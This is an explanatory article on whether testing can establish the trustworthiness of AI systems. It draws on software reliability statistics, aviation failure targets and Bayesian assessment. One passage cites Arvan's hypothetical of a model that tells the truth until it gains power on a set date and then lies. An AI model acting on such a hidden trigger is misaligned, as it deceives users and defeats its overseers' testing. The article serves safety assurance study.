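# Can exhaustive testing show that an advanced AI system is trustworthy?

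## What exhaustive testing is, and the argument that it cannot work for AI

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input, or every sequence of inputs, that it could receive, and checking every result. Engineers do this for a few small programs and circuits. Almost everything else has too many possible inputs, so computer scientists have spent more than half a century working out what else could justify relying on a machine. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, have revived the question. Some writers argue that because nobody can test such a system completely, testing cannot make it trustworthy.

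### The parts of a test

A software test has four parts: an input, the program, the output, and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that takes a year and returns true if it is a leap year. For the input 1900, the correct output is false. The oracle is the calendar rule that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. They partly get around it with indirect checks, such as running two programs that should agree and investigating any disagreement.

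The input space is the set of all inputs the program could receive. If the year is a 32-bit integer, there are 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. At a million calls a second, an exhaustive test would take a little over an hour.

Testers usually pick a handful of inputs instead and measure coverage, the share of the relevant inputs, behaviours or program parts that their tests exercise. Testing the leap-year function on 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 runs every branch of its code, so branch coverage is complete. Those tests can still miss a bug. If the programmer typed 200 where the rule has 400, all four tests would pass, because 2000 is divisible by 200 and 1900 is not, but the function would wrongly report 1800 and 2200 as leap years.

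Whether this mistake matters depends on who uses the program. A payroll office will never ask about 1800, while an archive of parish registers might ask every day. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in real use; Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described it as the inputs together with their relative frequencies. It allows a precise definition of failure probability, the chance that one use, drawn from the profile, ends in failure. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and an oracle that makes no mistakes, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

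failure probability = Σ O(x) · P(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and O(x) is 1 if the output on x is a failure and 0 otherwise. If one in 500 of the archive's queries concerns the year 1800, and none concerns any other affected year, the program's failure probability at the archive is 0.002. The same faulty program has a failure probability of zero at the payroll office.

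The tests so far have been black-box tests, which judge a system only by its inputs and outputs. Reading the code can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The leap-year function depends only on the year's remainders when divided by 4, 100 and 400 (or 200, with the typing error), so two years that differ by a multiple of 400 must get the same answer. Testing 400 consecutive years is therefore enough to check all 4.3 billion, and would have exposed the error.

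### Testing, evaluation, verification and assurance

People in AI talk about evaluation more often than about testing. An evaluation measures how well a model performs on a chosen set of tasks, usually as a score. Zhao stresses that such a score is different from a claim about reliability, which concerns failures in future use under stated conditions. Evaluators often choose hard tasks to expose weaknesses, so the share of tasks a model fails does not show how often it will fail for a particular user.

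Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written specification. The proof covers every input, but it shows only that the system meets the specification. Hillel Wayne writes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a proved program can still go wrong if the specification is mistaken or incomplete, or if it rests on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

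Assurance is the wider process of justifying a claim about a system with evidence and argument, which can include both tests and proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only very rarely, at a stated rate such as once in a million demands.

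Trustworthiness here means justified confidence that a system will do what people rely on it to do, under stated conditions and at a stated failure rate. At a 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025), Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance distinguished whether a technology works as expected from whether people trust it, which a survey can measure. Confidence in the system must also remain justified after release. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that even a flawless evaluation before release captures only one moment in a system's life.

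### Dijkstra's multiplier

The classic case against exhaustive testing concerns a circuit far simpler than any AI model. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a computer at his university in Eindhoven multiplied correctly. The machine multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. Each integer has 2^27 possible values, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra put the machine's speed at 2^14 multiplications a second, about 16,000, and did the division:

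2^54 / 2^14 = 2^40 seconds ≈ 10^12 seconds ≈ 10^7 days ≈ 30,000 years

Faster hardware has made it feasible to test every case in this example. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second would get through all 2^54 in about seven months, and a thousand such processors would need about five hours. But computers now also multiply longer numbers. A 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 possible multiplications, which would take the same single processor about 10^22 years. Each bit added to both factors quadruples the time.

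Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, argued that every multiplication the multiplier can perform has to be right, even though it will perform only a minute fraction of them before someone scraps it. Nobody can tell in advance which ones it will have to perform, and a programmer who writes "the product of a and b" is relying on all of them. Testing a sample would not be enough, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

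Dijkstra concluded from the example that confidence has to come from the structure of the mechanism, though people quote this less often than the dictum. The difficulty arises only for someone who treats the multiplier as a black box. An engineer who studies the circuit can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too, so fewer tests are needed, as with the leap years. Programmers should therefore write programs whose structure keeps that reasoning short.

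The dictum is too strong if taken literally, and Wayne lists the exceptions. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, testing every input proves the program correct. If the set is too large, a tester can still prove the program correct for part of it by testing every input in that part, such as all dates within 10,000 years of today. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that success on one member of a class implies success on the rest, and test one member of each class.

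Some computer arithmetic has been tested exhaustively. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) reports a test on every single-precision number between 1 and 2, about 8.4 million in all, combined with eight possible sizes of error. The code returned the correctly rounded result every time. *RLIBM-32* (2021) describes a library that gives correctly rounded results for ten mathematical functions on all 32-bit floating-point inputs. The corresponding functions in Intel's library and in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, do not round correctly on every input, although programmers had relied on both libraries for years. Exhaustive testing suits such functions because the input space is small, the result depends only on the input, and mathematics defines the right answer exactly.

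### Counting the prompts

A language model has none of these advantages. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, about a paragraph. A computer that tried 10^18 prompts a second would need 10^482 seconds to try them all, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

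Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, excluding the gibberish would leave 10^100 prompts.

The count is also far too low. Models usually generate their words partly at random, so a single run doesn't show every way a model might respond to a prompt. In a conversation, each reply depends on everything that came before, and there are 10^500,000 possible conversations of 100,000 tokens. A model with tools also receives input that the user didn't type, including web pages, files and the output of other programs.

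Even with unlimited time for testing, someone would have to judge the answers. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes systems such as chess programs and autopilots, where a mathematical relation between input and output defines correctness, from language models, whose answers a person has to interpret. Answers to factual questions can still be clearly right or wrong, but Sifakis holds that test results on bias or fairness have no objective value. The argument against exhaustive testing works without that stronger claim, because judging is slow and competent judges disagree.

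The shortcuts that work for ordinary software are also unavailable for AI. Testers of a conventional program can count the lines and branches their tests cover, but Sifakis sees no comparable measure for a neural network or for questions in natural language. Grouping inputs, which cut the leap-year tests to 400, works only when there is reason to think the system will handle every input in a group alike. But in simulations Sifakis cites, AI driving systems that coped with a difficult traffic scene could fail in an easier version with fewer obstacles around the car.

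### The argument in premises

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, gives a popular version of the argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. Users can type practically anything, and developers can place a model in endlessly many situations, so any set of tests covers only a tiny part of what could happen. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell people the truth until it gains power over them on a certain date and then lie. Every test result before that date fits both rules equally well. The same reasoning applies to a multiplier that is right on every pair of numbers anyone has tried and wrong on the others. Dijkstra's answer in that case was to look inside the multiplier. Arvan argues that this won't work for language models, because studies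 of a model's internals also rest on a small sample of situations.

At the 2025 panel the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the point in terms of bugs: a tester who finds two and fixes them has not proved that none remain. Together with older worries about changing a system after testing it, and about the cost of checking it, such claims make up an argument with three stated premises:

1. Safety-critical use requires near-complete verification.
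2. Small changes to the design of an AI system can break its capabilities, so test results do not carry over to the changed system.
3. The cost of complete testing grows exponentially with capability.

Therefore testing cannot establish that an advanced AI system is trustworthy.

The demand for near-complete verification has a respectable source in safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby write that, for the most critical conventional systems, testing "must be supported by near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They apply "near-complete" to the engineers' understanding of the system rather than to the testing.

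Zhao warns that a new software version, new hardware, a new configuration or a new environment can each invalidate a claim about a system's reliability. The argument against exhaustive testing depends on a stronger premise, that even a small change normally invalidates the earlier test results.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that the work of verification grows exponentially with a system's "expressiveness," and adds that growing capability pushes society's safety requirements toward perfection. The number of possible prompts, 10^500 in this case, grows exponentially with prompt length, but a more capable model with the same vocabulary and maximum prompt length has exactly as many possible prompts as a weaker one. The count alone therefore doesn't show that more capable models take more work to verify. Yao tries to establish that link with theorems about computational complexity.

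Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They establish that complete testing is infeasible and that developers would have to repeat it after each change. The argument also needs the premise, which its proponents seldom state, that no weaker evidence would be good enough. But a claim of trustworthiness includes a failure rate, and if that rate is above zero, the claim can be true even if the system fails on some untried inputs, provided those inputs are rare enough in use.

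Musa and Ackerman began from the same facts as Dijkstra: the possible combinations of inputs outnumber the feasible tests by many orders of magnitude, and a run that succeeds may differ from one that fails by a single bit among thousands. They proposed replacing certainty with a statistical claim, for example that, with a given level of confidence, the probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without a failure in a defined environment is at least 0.995. They conceded that purists might find this unsatisfactory. A defender of the argument could add that 0.995 is far too low for a nuclear reactor, and that nobody can write down the operational profile of a general-purpose model whose users include people hunting for the rare input that makes it fail. The strength of the first reply depends on how low the failure rate must be.

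## How reliable a safety-critical system must be

The best-known reliability target in engineering comes from civil aviation, where each kind of catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). A failure is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, explains the standard behind this number, which is that no such failure should be expected during the entire working life of all aircraft of one type.

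### Where one in a billion comes from

Bloomfield and Rushby derive the figure from the size of a fleet. The aircraft of one modern type make between 10^8 and 10^9 flights in total, lasting about 90 minutes on average. At the upper end, that gives:

10^9 flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10^9 hours

The failure rate therefore has to be around 10^-9 per hour or lower. This figure is approximate, since at exactly that rate the fleet would suffer the failure once or twice in its lifetime.

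Regulators originally reached the number by another route. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde started from the accident record, which showed about one severe accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, so they allowed a new design one such accident per ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together. To avoid this, they assumed that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

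10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour

*System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, states that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The FAA has kept the 10^-9 figure because aircraft designed under this system have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat the number as a goal for the accident rate.

The FAA allows less serious failures to happen more often. Its limit is about 10^-7 per hour for a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people; 10^-5 for a major one; and 10^-3 for a minor one, such as a fault that slightly increases the crew's workload.

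No single component is reliable enough to meet the strictest target. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) gives about 10^-5 failures per hour as a realistic rate for hardware. Engineers therefore use redundancy to meet the target. If a catastrophe requires two units to fail in the same hour, its probability is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, but only if the units fail independently. Manufacturers therefore also have to look for common causes, such as a fire or a design error that could disable both.

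### Targets for other machines

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, a little over ten for every billion miles driven. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At an average speed of 30 mph, that is 3 × 10^-8 deaths per hour, which they round to 10^-7. They doubt the public would accept that death rate. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human driving would be about as strict as aviation's, or stricter.

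Bloomfield and Rushby describe the assurance needed for a failure rate of 10^-3 as weak, for 10^-6 as modest, and for 10^-9 as strong. They suggest "exceptional" assurance, at perhaps 10^-12, for AI that could threaten human existence. They call these figures speculative, because the right one depends on how many systems are in use, what people do with them and what harm they can cause.

Many industries sort safety functions into levels. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collects the approximate failure rates associated with these levels and with those of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard. The table lists these rates beside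 the four bands.

| Failures per hour | Assurance band | IEC 61508 | Aviation software | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | Weak | | D | |
| 10^-5 | | SIL 1 | C | |
| 10^-6 | Modest | SIL 2 | | A |
| 10^-7 | | SIL 3 | B | B and C |
| 10^-8 | | SIL 4 | | D |
| 10^-9 | Strong | | A | |
| 10^-12 | Exceptional | | | |

How strict a failure rate is depends on whether it is counted per use or per hour. For equipment that operates only occasionally, IEC 61508 counts failures per use, and its highest level, SIL 4, allows about one in 10,000. An emergency shutdown system that a plant needs once a year would fail at a rate of 10^-4 per year, or about 10^-8 per hour, which is also the hourly figure for SIL 4. A system in constant use needs a much lower failure rate per use to meet an hourly target. Lohn calculates that an image classifier handling ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of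 99.999997% to make one error in 1,000 hours, the rate for aviation's level D.

### What the levels demand besides tests

A software level is not a measured failure rate. Lohn quotes DO-178C's warning that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of software errors as they do random hardware failures. The JAA likewise considered it infeasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain in software after testing.

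The level instead determines how rigorously developers must work. Under DO-178C, they must meet objectives for the software's whole life cycle and produce evidence that they have. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* lists the processes involved as planning, development, verification, version control, quality assurance and liaison with the certifying authority.

The FAA considers exhaustive testing suitable for simple systems with few functions. For complex or closely connected systems, it accepts that such testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the systems could be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers may then use a process called development assurance, in which they identify the requirements, check that these are correct and complete, verify that the design meets them, and show that it can keep a fault from spreading. Regulators therefore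 certify aircraft against one of the strictest targets in engineering without complete testing.

### Three meanings of near-complete verification

The premise that safety-critical use requires near-complete verification could mean that the system must fail very rarely, that tests must cover every input, or that people must understand nearly all of its design. A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

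Exhaustive testing is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. The faulty leap-year program never fails at the payroll office, although nobody there has tested every year. A multiplier might pass a test on every pair of numbers and still be part of a computer whose hardware breaks down every 100,000 hours. Engineers who understand the multiplier's circuit can be confident about pairs they haven't tested. But understanding a system doesn't guarantee that it is reliable either, since an engineer may know exactly why a valve sticks once a month.

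The near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby call for is a means to a very low failure rate. Testing alone cannot establish a rate of 10^-9 per hour, because it would take about a billion hours, so confidence must also come from the design. Engineers check that the specification captures the safety requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything extra, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. If these checks give good reason to believe that the system has few or no faults, a feasible amount of testing can provide the remaining confidence.

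Engineers don't need to understand every part of a system equally well. They separate the critical parts from the rest and keep those critical parts small. But they do have to understand how the parts interact. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in many disasters, components that worked as specified interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Testing each component separately, even on every input, would not expose such a problem.

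Regulators can certify an aircraft type before its manufacturer has proved that it will be safe for its whole lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000. Regulators initially need confidence in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

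If the first premise is about understanding, it poses a more serious problem for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can currently understand a machine-learning system well enough, because its behaviour emerges from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque. If testing can't establish 10^-9 and that understanding is missing, nobody can justify a claim of 10^-9 for the model on its own. Revised in this way, the premise rules out some uses of AI, but not those that need only 10^-3, or critical systems in which simpler, well-understood components guard against the model's mistakes.

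### Whether capability drives the tolerated error to zero

A defender of the argument can reply that advanced AI will not stay in the undemanding uses. Yao develops this reply from the frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, a standard tool of risk analysis. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths in an accident, N, and the vertical axis shows its frequency, F. The curve marks the highest acceptable frequency for an accident of each size. Yao writes the limit as:

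F × N^α ≤ k, with α at least 1

Suppose k is 10^-3 per year. If α is 1, the limit for an accident that kills ten people is once in 10,000 years, and the limit for one that kills 1,000 is once in a million years. At these limits, both kinds of accident add the same expected number of deaths per year. If α is 2, the limit for the accident that kills 1,000 drops to once in a billion years. Choosing a value above 1 means treating large disasters as especially bad, beyond the number of deaths expected from them.

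Yao applies this to a system with capability C that could do damage D(C). The possible damage grows with capability, and the acceptable probability of a catastrophe falls in proportion to D(C)^-α. Yao's "alignment error" is, roughly, the share of inputs on which the system behaves unsafely. Risk never falls as this error rises, so the tolerated error must shrink too. Yao's theorem is that the tolerated error tends to zero as capability tends to infinity.

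The proof is by contradiction. Suppose society could tolerate some fixed error above zero, however capable systems became. That error carries a fixed, nonzero probability of catastrophe. But the acceptable probability of catastrophe falls towards zero as capability grows, so at some level of capability it drops below the probability that the error carries. Society can then no longer tolerate the error, which contradicts the supposition.

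The proof requires the acceptable probability to approach zero, and Yao gets this by assuming that damage grows without limit. But damage could keep growing while staying below a ceiling. If damage means deaths among people now alive, the ceiling is about eight billion. With k at 10^-3 and α at 1, the acceptable frequency of killing everyone is then about 10^-13 per year, which is tiny but not zero. Yao also lists as an assumption that the required error approaches zero for highly capable systems, which the theorem is supposed to show.

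A more practical difficulty is that a limit sets no requirement for any actual system. Yao doesn't specify a unit for capability or how fast the tolerated error must fall as capability grows. If C is capability, tolerated errors of 1/C and 1/log C both tend to zero as C increases. But when C is a billion, the first is one in a billion and the second, using base-10 logarithms, is one in nine.

Yao bases the figure of 10^-9 on the claim that society will demand such reliability of high-impact systems, not on the theorem. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with that error rate would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. The calculation treats every error as a catastrophe, although Yao's definition of alignment error includes unsafe outputs that do only slight harm. It also replaces aviation's rate per hour with a rate per decision. At 1,000 decisions a second, one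 catastrophe per billion hours would mean about 3 × 10^-16 per decision. Whether anyone should demand that rate depends on what the decisions control.

The same model can do far more damage when it has authority to make payments or operate a power station than when it drafts letters for someone to read. Yao's proof uses a single relation between error and catastrophe at every level of capability, so it doesn't account for changes in permissions or safeguards. The car safety standard ISO 26262 does consider such circumstances. It bases the required safety level on how badly a failure could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can keep control. Lohn notes that some systems will move to a higher level as automation leaves drivers less able to step in.

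Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make a similar point about the most capable general-purpose models. They accept capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, but the danger also depends on how many malicious people can use a model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Yao's best answer is that highly capable systems will exploit the boundaries people set for them. If so, developers need assurance that the restrictions will hold.

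AI developers seldom state a tolerable failure rate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In their frameworks, many developers are less systematic about a model's permissions and the setting in which people use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's framework, and recommended that the company state the maximum probability and severity of harm it would accept. Koessler and colleagues also favour such limits in principle, but for now they would use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

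### Human error, benefits and shared faults

Many uses don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10^-9. If a writing assistant makes a poor suggestion once in 1,000 uses, its user loses a few seconds. When a system takes over human work, it may be fair to compare it with the people who do that work now. Lohn observes that certification procedures have developed over a century to accommodate fallible humans within reasonably reliable systems. Pilots and nuclear operators qualify through education and supervised hours, without being tested on every situation they could meet. Under the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones.

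How risky a new AI model appears depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare a new model's risk with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, the total risk can rise unnoticed.

Some regulators also weigh safety against its cost. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 10^-4 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

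A stricter safety target can lead to more deaths if it delays a system that is already safer than people. If self-driving cars that caused one death per billion miles replaced all human driving in the United States, deaths would fall from 40,000 a year to under 4,000. Keeping those cars off the roads until they were 100 times safer than human drivers would therefore mean about 36,000 more deaths for each year of delay. For the most capable AI, however, uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly under those conditions.

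Comparing average error rates also hides how failures cluster. Suppose a million people do the same job, and each independently makes a serious mistake on one day in 1,000. Together they make about 1,000 mistakes a day, and almost never more than 1,100. A million copies of one model could have the same average error rate but all fail on the same day. They would then make no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000 and a million mistakes on the remaining day. Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they receive different inputs.

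Lohn points out that variety among human operators gives some protection against failure across a whole fleet. The same variety makes it too expensive to test every operator in depth, whereas one thorough set of tests can serve every copy of a model. But even if the copies fail independently, a million of them, each with a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, will produce a failure every 1,000 hours on average, or about every six weeks.

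Irreversible harm is a harder case because aviation's safety record depends on learning from failure. Investigators study incidents, and the FAA orders corrections or grounds a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this approach for new technologies when society can absorb some failures. They reject it as the main safeguard where a failure would be existential or irreversible, since nobody could apply the lesson. They would still use its methods to detect near misses, so that people can intervene before a system reaches a critical stage of development or deployment.

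## What a finite number of tests can show

A tester can support a claim about failure probability after trying only a tiny part of the input space. The tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, runs the system on each and counts the failures. The strength of the claim depends on the number of tests, not on the number of possible inputs. A language model with 10^500 possible prompts therefore needs no more tests than a small program to support the same claim.

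### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of what happened on other uses. It then gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, the system will pass 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that p is any lower. It will pass 3,000 in a row only about 5% of the time. Setting the probability of a clean run to 5% gives the general rule:

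(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n clean tests, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n. This means that a system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that the system meets the bound also depends on how likely that was before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

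For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood (*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, 2000) therefore asks for about 4,600 runs without a failure to support a claimed failure probability of 10^-3, and 46,000 to support 10^-4.

If one test fails, the tester has to work out how often a bad system would fail once or not at all:

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/n, so a single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half.

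| Failure probability to show, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Time at one test a second | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 4,700 |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 35 days | 4.7 million |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 95 years | 4.7 billion |

The last column applies only if the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. A tester who plans 3,000 tests, sees a failure and then extends the run to 4,700 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 would then pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

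### Why testing alone cannot reach aviation's target

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what such arithmetic means for flight-control software. In their model, a program receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with the same small probability p. The probability of at least one failure by time t is:

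1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

Butler and Finelli set a target failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs during the flight, so it may fail on no more than about 3 in 10^15 of them. An engineer testing one copy of a program that just met this target would wait an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1,141,550 years, to see a failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. A failure-free test long enough to give 95% confidence that the program meets the target would take three times as long in each case. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

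Testing takes much less time for a system that people rarely use. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs 16 days of testing. At one input a day, it needs 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

Developers usually repair the faults they find, so the final version should be better than its test history suggests. Engineers try to estimate this improvement with reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target. The 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10^14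 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. His main objection to using reliability growth models for safety-critical software is that the latest repair may have introduced a new and worse fault. A cautious evaluator would therefore count only the tests passed without failure since that repair.

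Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave a simple rule for what a clean record predicts. If a system has run for n hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours without failure are about even. One way to get this result is to treat every value of the failure probability as equally likely before testing. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives the chance of m more clean tests after n clean ones:

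(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 will be is about 9%. The rule is consistent with the 3/n bound. A second clean run of n tests would have only a 5% chance if the failure probability were as high as 3/n, and would be certain if it were zero. The 50% figure reflects the tester's uncertainty about where in that range the failure probability lies.

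According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding what engineers already know

The even-odds rule applies when the test record is the only evidence. Engineers who have studied a design, checked its code and watched similar systems in service have more evidence. In Bayesian inference, before testing, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and then update it with the test results.

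Few people can justify a complete prior, however. When the tests produce few failures or none, details of the prior that the assessor chose for mathematical convenience can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the assessor specifies a demanding target, ε, and a confidence, θ, that the system already meets it. For example, an assessor who is 90% confident that a simple program has no faults would set θ to 0.9 and ε to zero.

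Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The assessor uses whichever one gives the least support to the claim at issue, say that the failure probability is below a bound b. When every test has passed, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above b. A system just above b is unacceptable but hard to catch, whereas one that failed half the time would soon give itself away. Bayes' theorem then gives the assessor's confidence after n clean tests:

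θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For the simple program and a bound of 0.001, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 747 clean tests, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. An assessor who began with 10% confidence would need about 5,100. The comparison with the 3/n rule is a little loose, because 95% here is the probability that the system meets the bound, which it is not under that rule. Tests cannot support a bound stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to expect a failure rate below ε.

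Bloomfield and Rushby use this method to improve on even odds. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 10n hours without failure is at least 96% even in the worst case, compared with 9% under the even-odds calculation. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the engineers' prior confidence. A system without faults never fails, so being 95% sure that it has none already implies at least a 95% chance of no future failures. The tests add about one percentage point, so the conclusion depends mostly on whether the 95% is justified.

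A tenfold gain makes it possible to build confidence in stages, as regulators do for a new aircraft type. Engineers call this bootstrapping. Suppose the system's lifetime use will be 10^9 hours, but the few copies in service during the first year will run for only 10^5 hours. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, 10^4 hours of testing are enough to begin. Each stage without a failure then supports one ten times as long, so five stages cover the whole lifetime.

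The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts bootstrapping when there is justified prior confidence. Even then, early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the first day and experience is used to reduce the estimate further.

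### Why neural networks rarely earn the prior

For a conventional program, engineers can base the prior on their checks of the design and on how often earlier programs that passed the same checks turned out to have faults. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that neural networks are too opaque for such checks. Developers cannot identify the part of a network that recognises pedestrians and compare it with a requirement.

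A prior that the system has no faults is also implausible for most neural networks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) assumes that an AI system will always have some shortcomings, and that developers cannot fix a misclassified image as they would fix a line of code. The assessor therefore has to defend a small but nonzero target failure rate, and good scores on earlier tests do little to support it if those tests were too few to show such a low rate.

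Engineers can gain some prior confidence without understanding the network. Zhao and colleagues note that self-driving cars can include a separate safety system with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a stop. If that system doesn't depend on machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The prior then covers the whole car, including its protection against the network's mistakes. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no equally simple way to stop safely, because recognising bad advice is hard.

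### When clean tests mislead

The calculations so far assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%, so neither test measures the accuracy a German user would experience.

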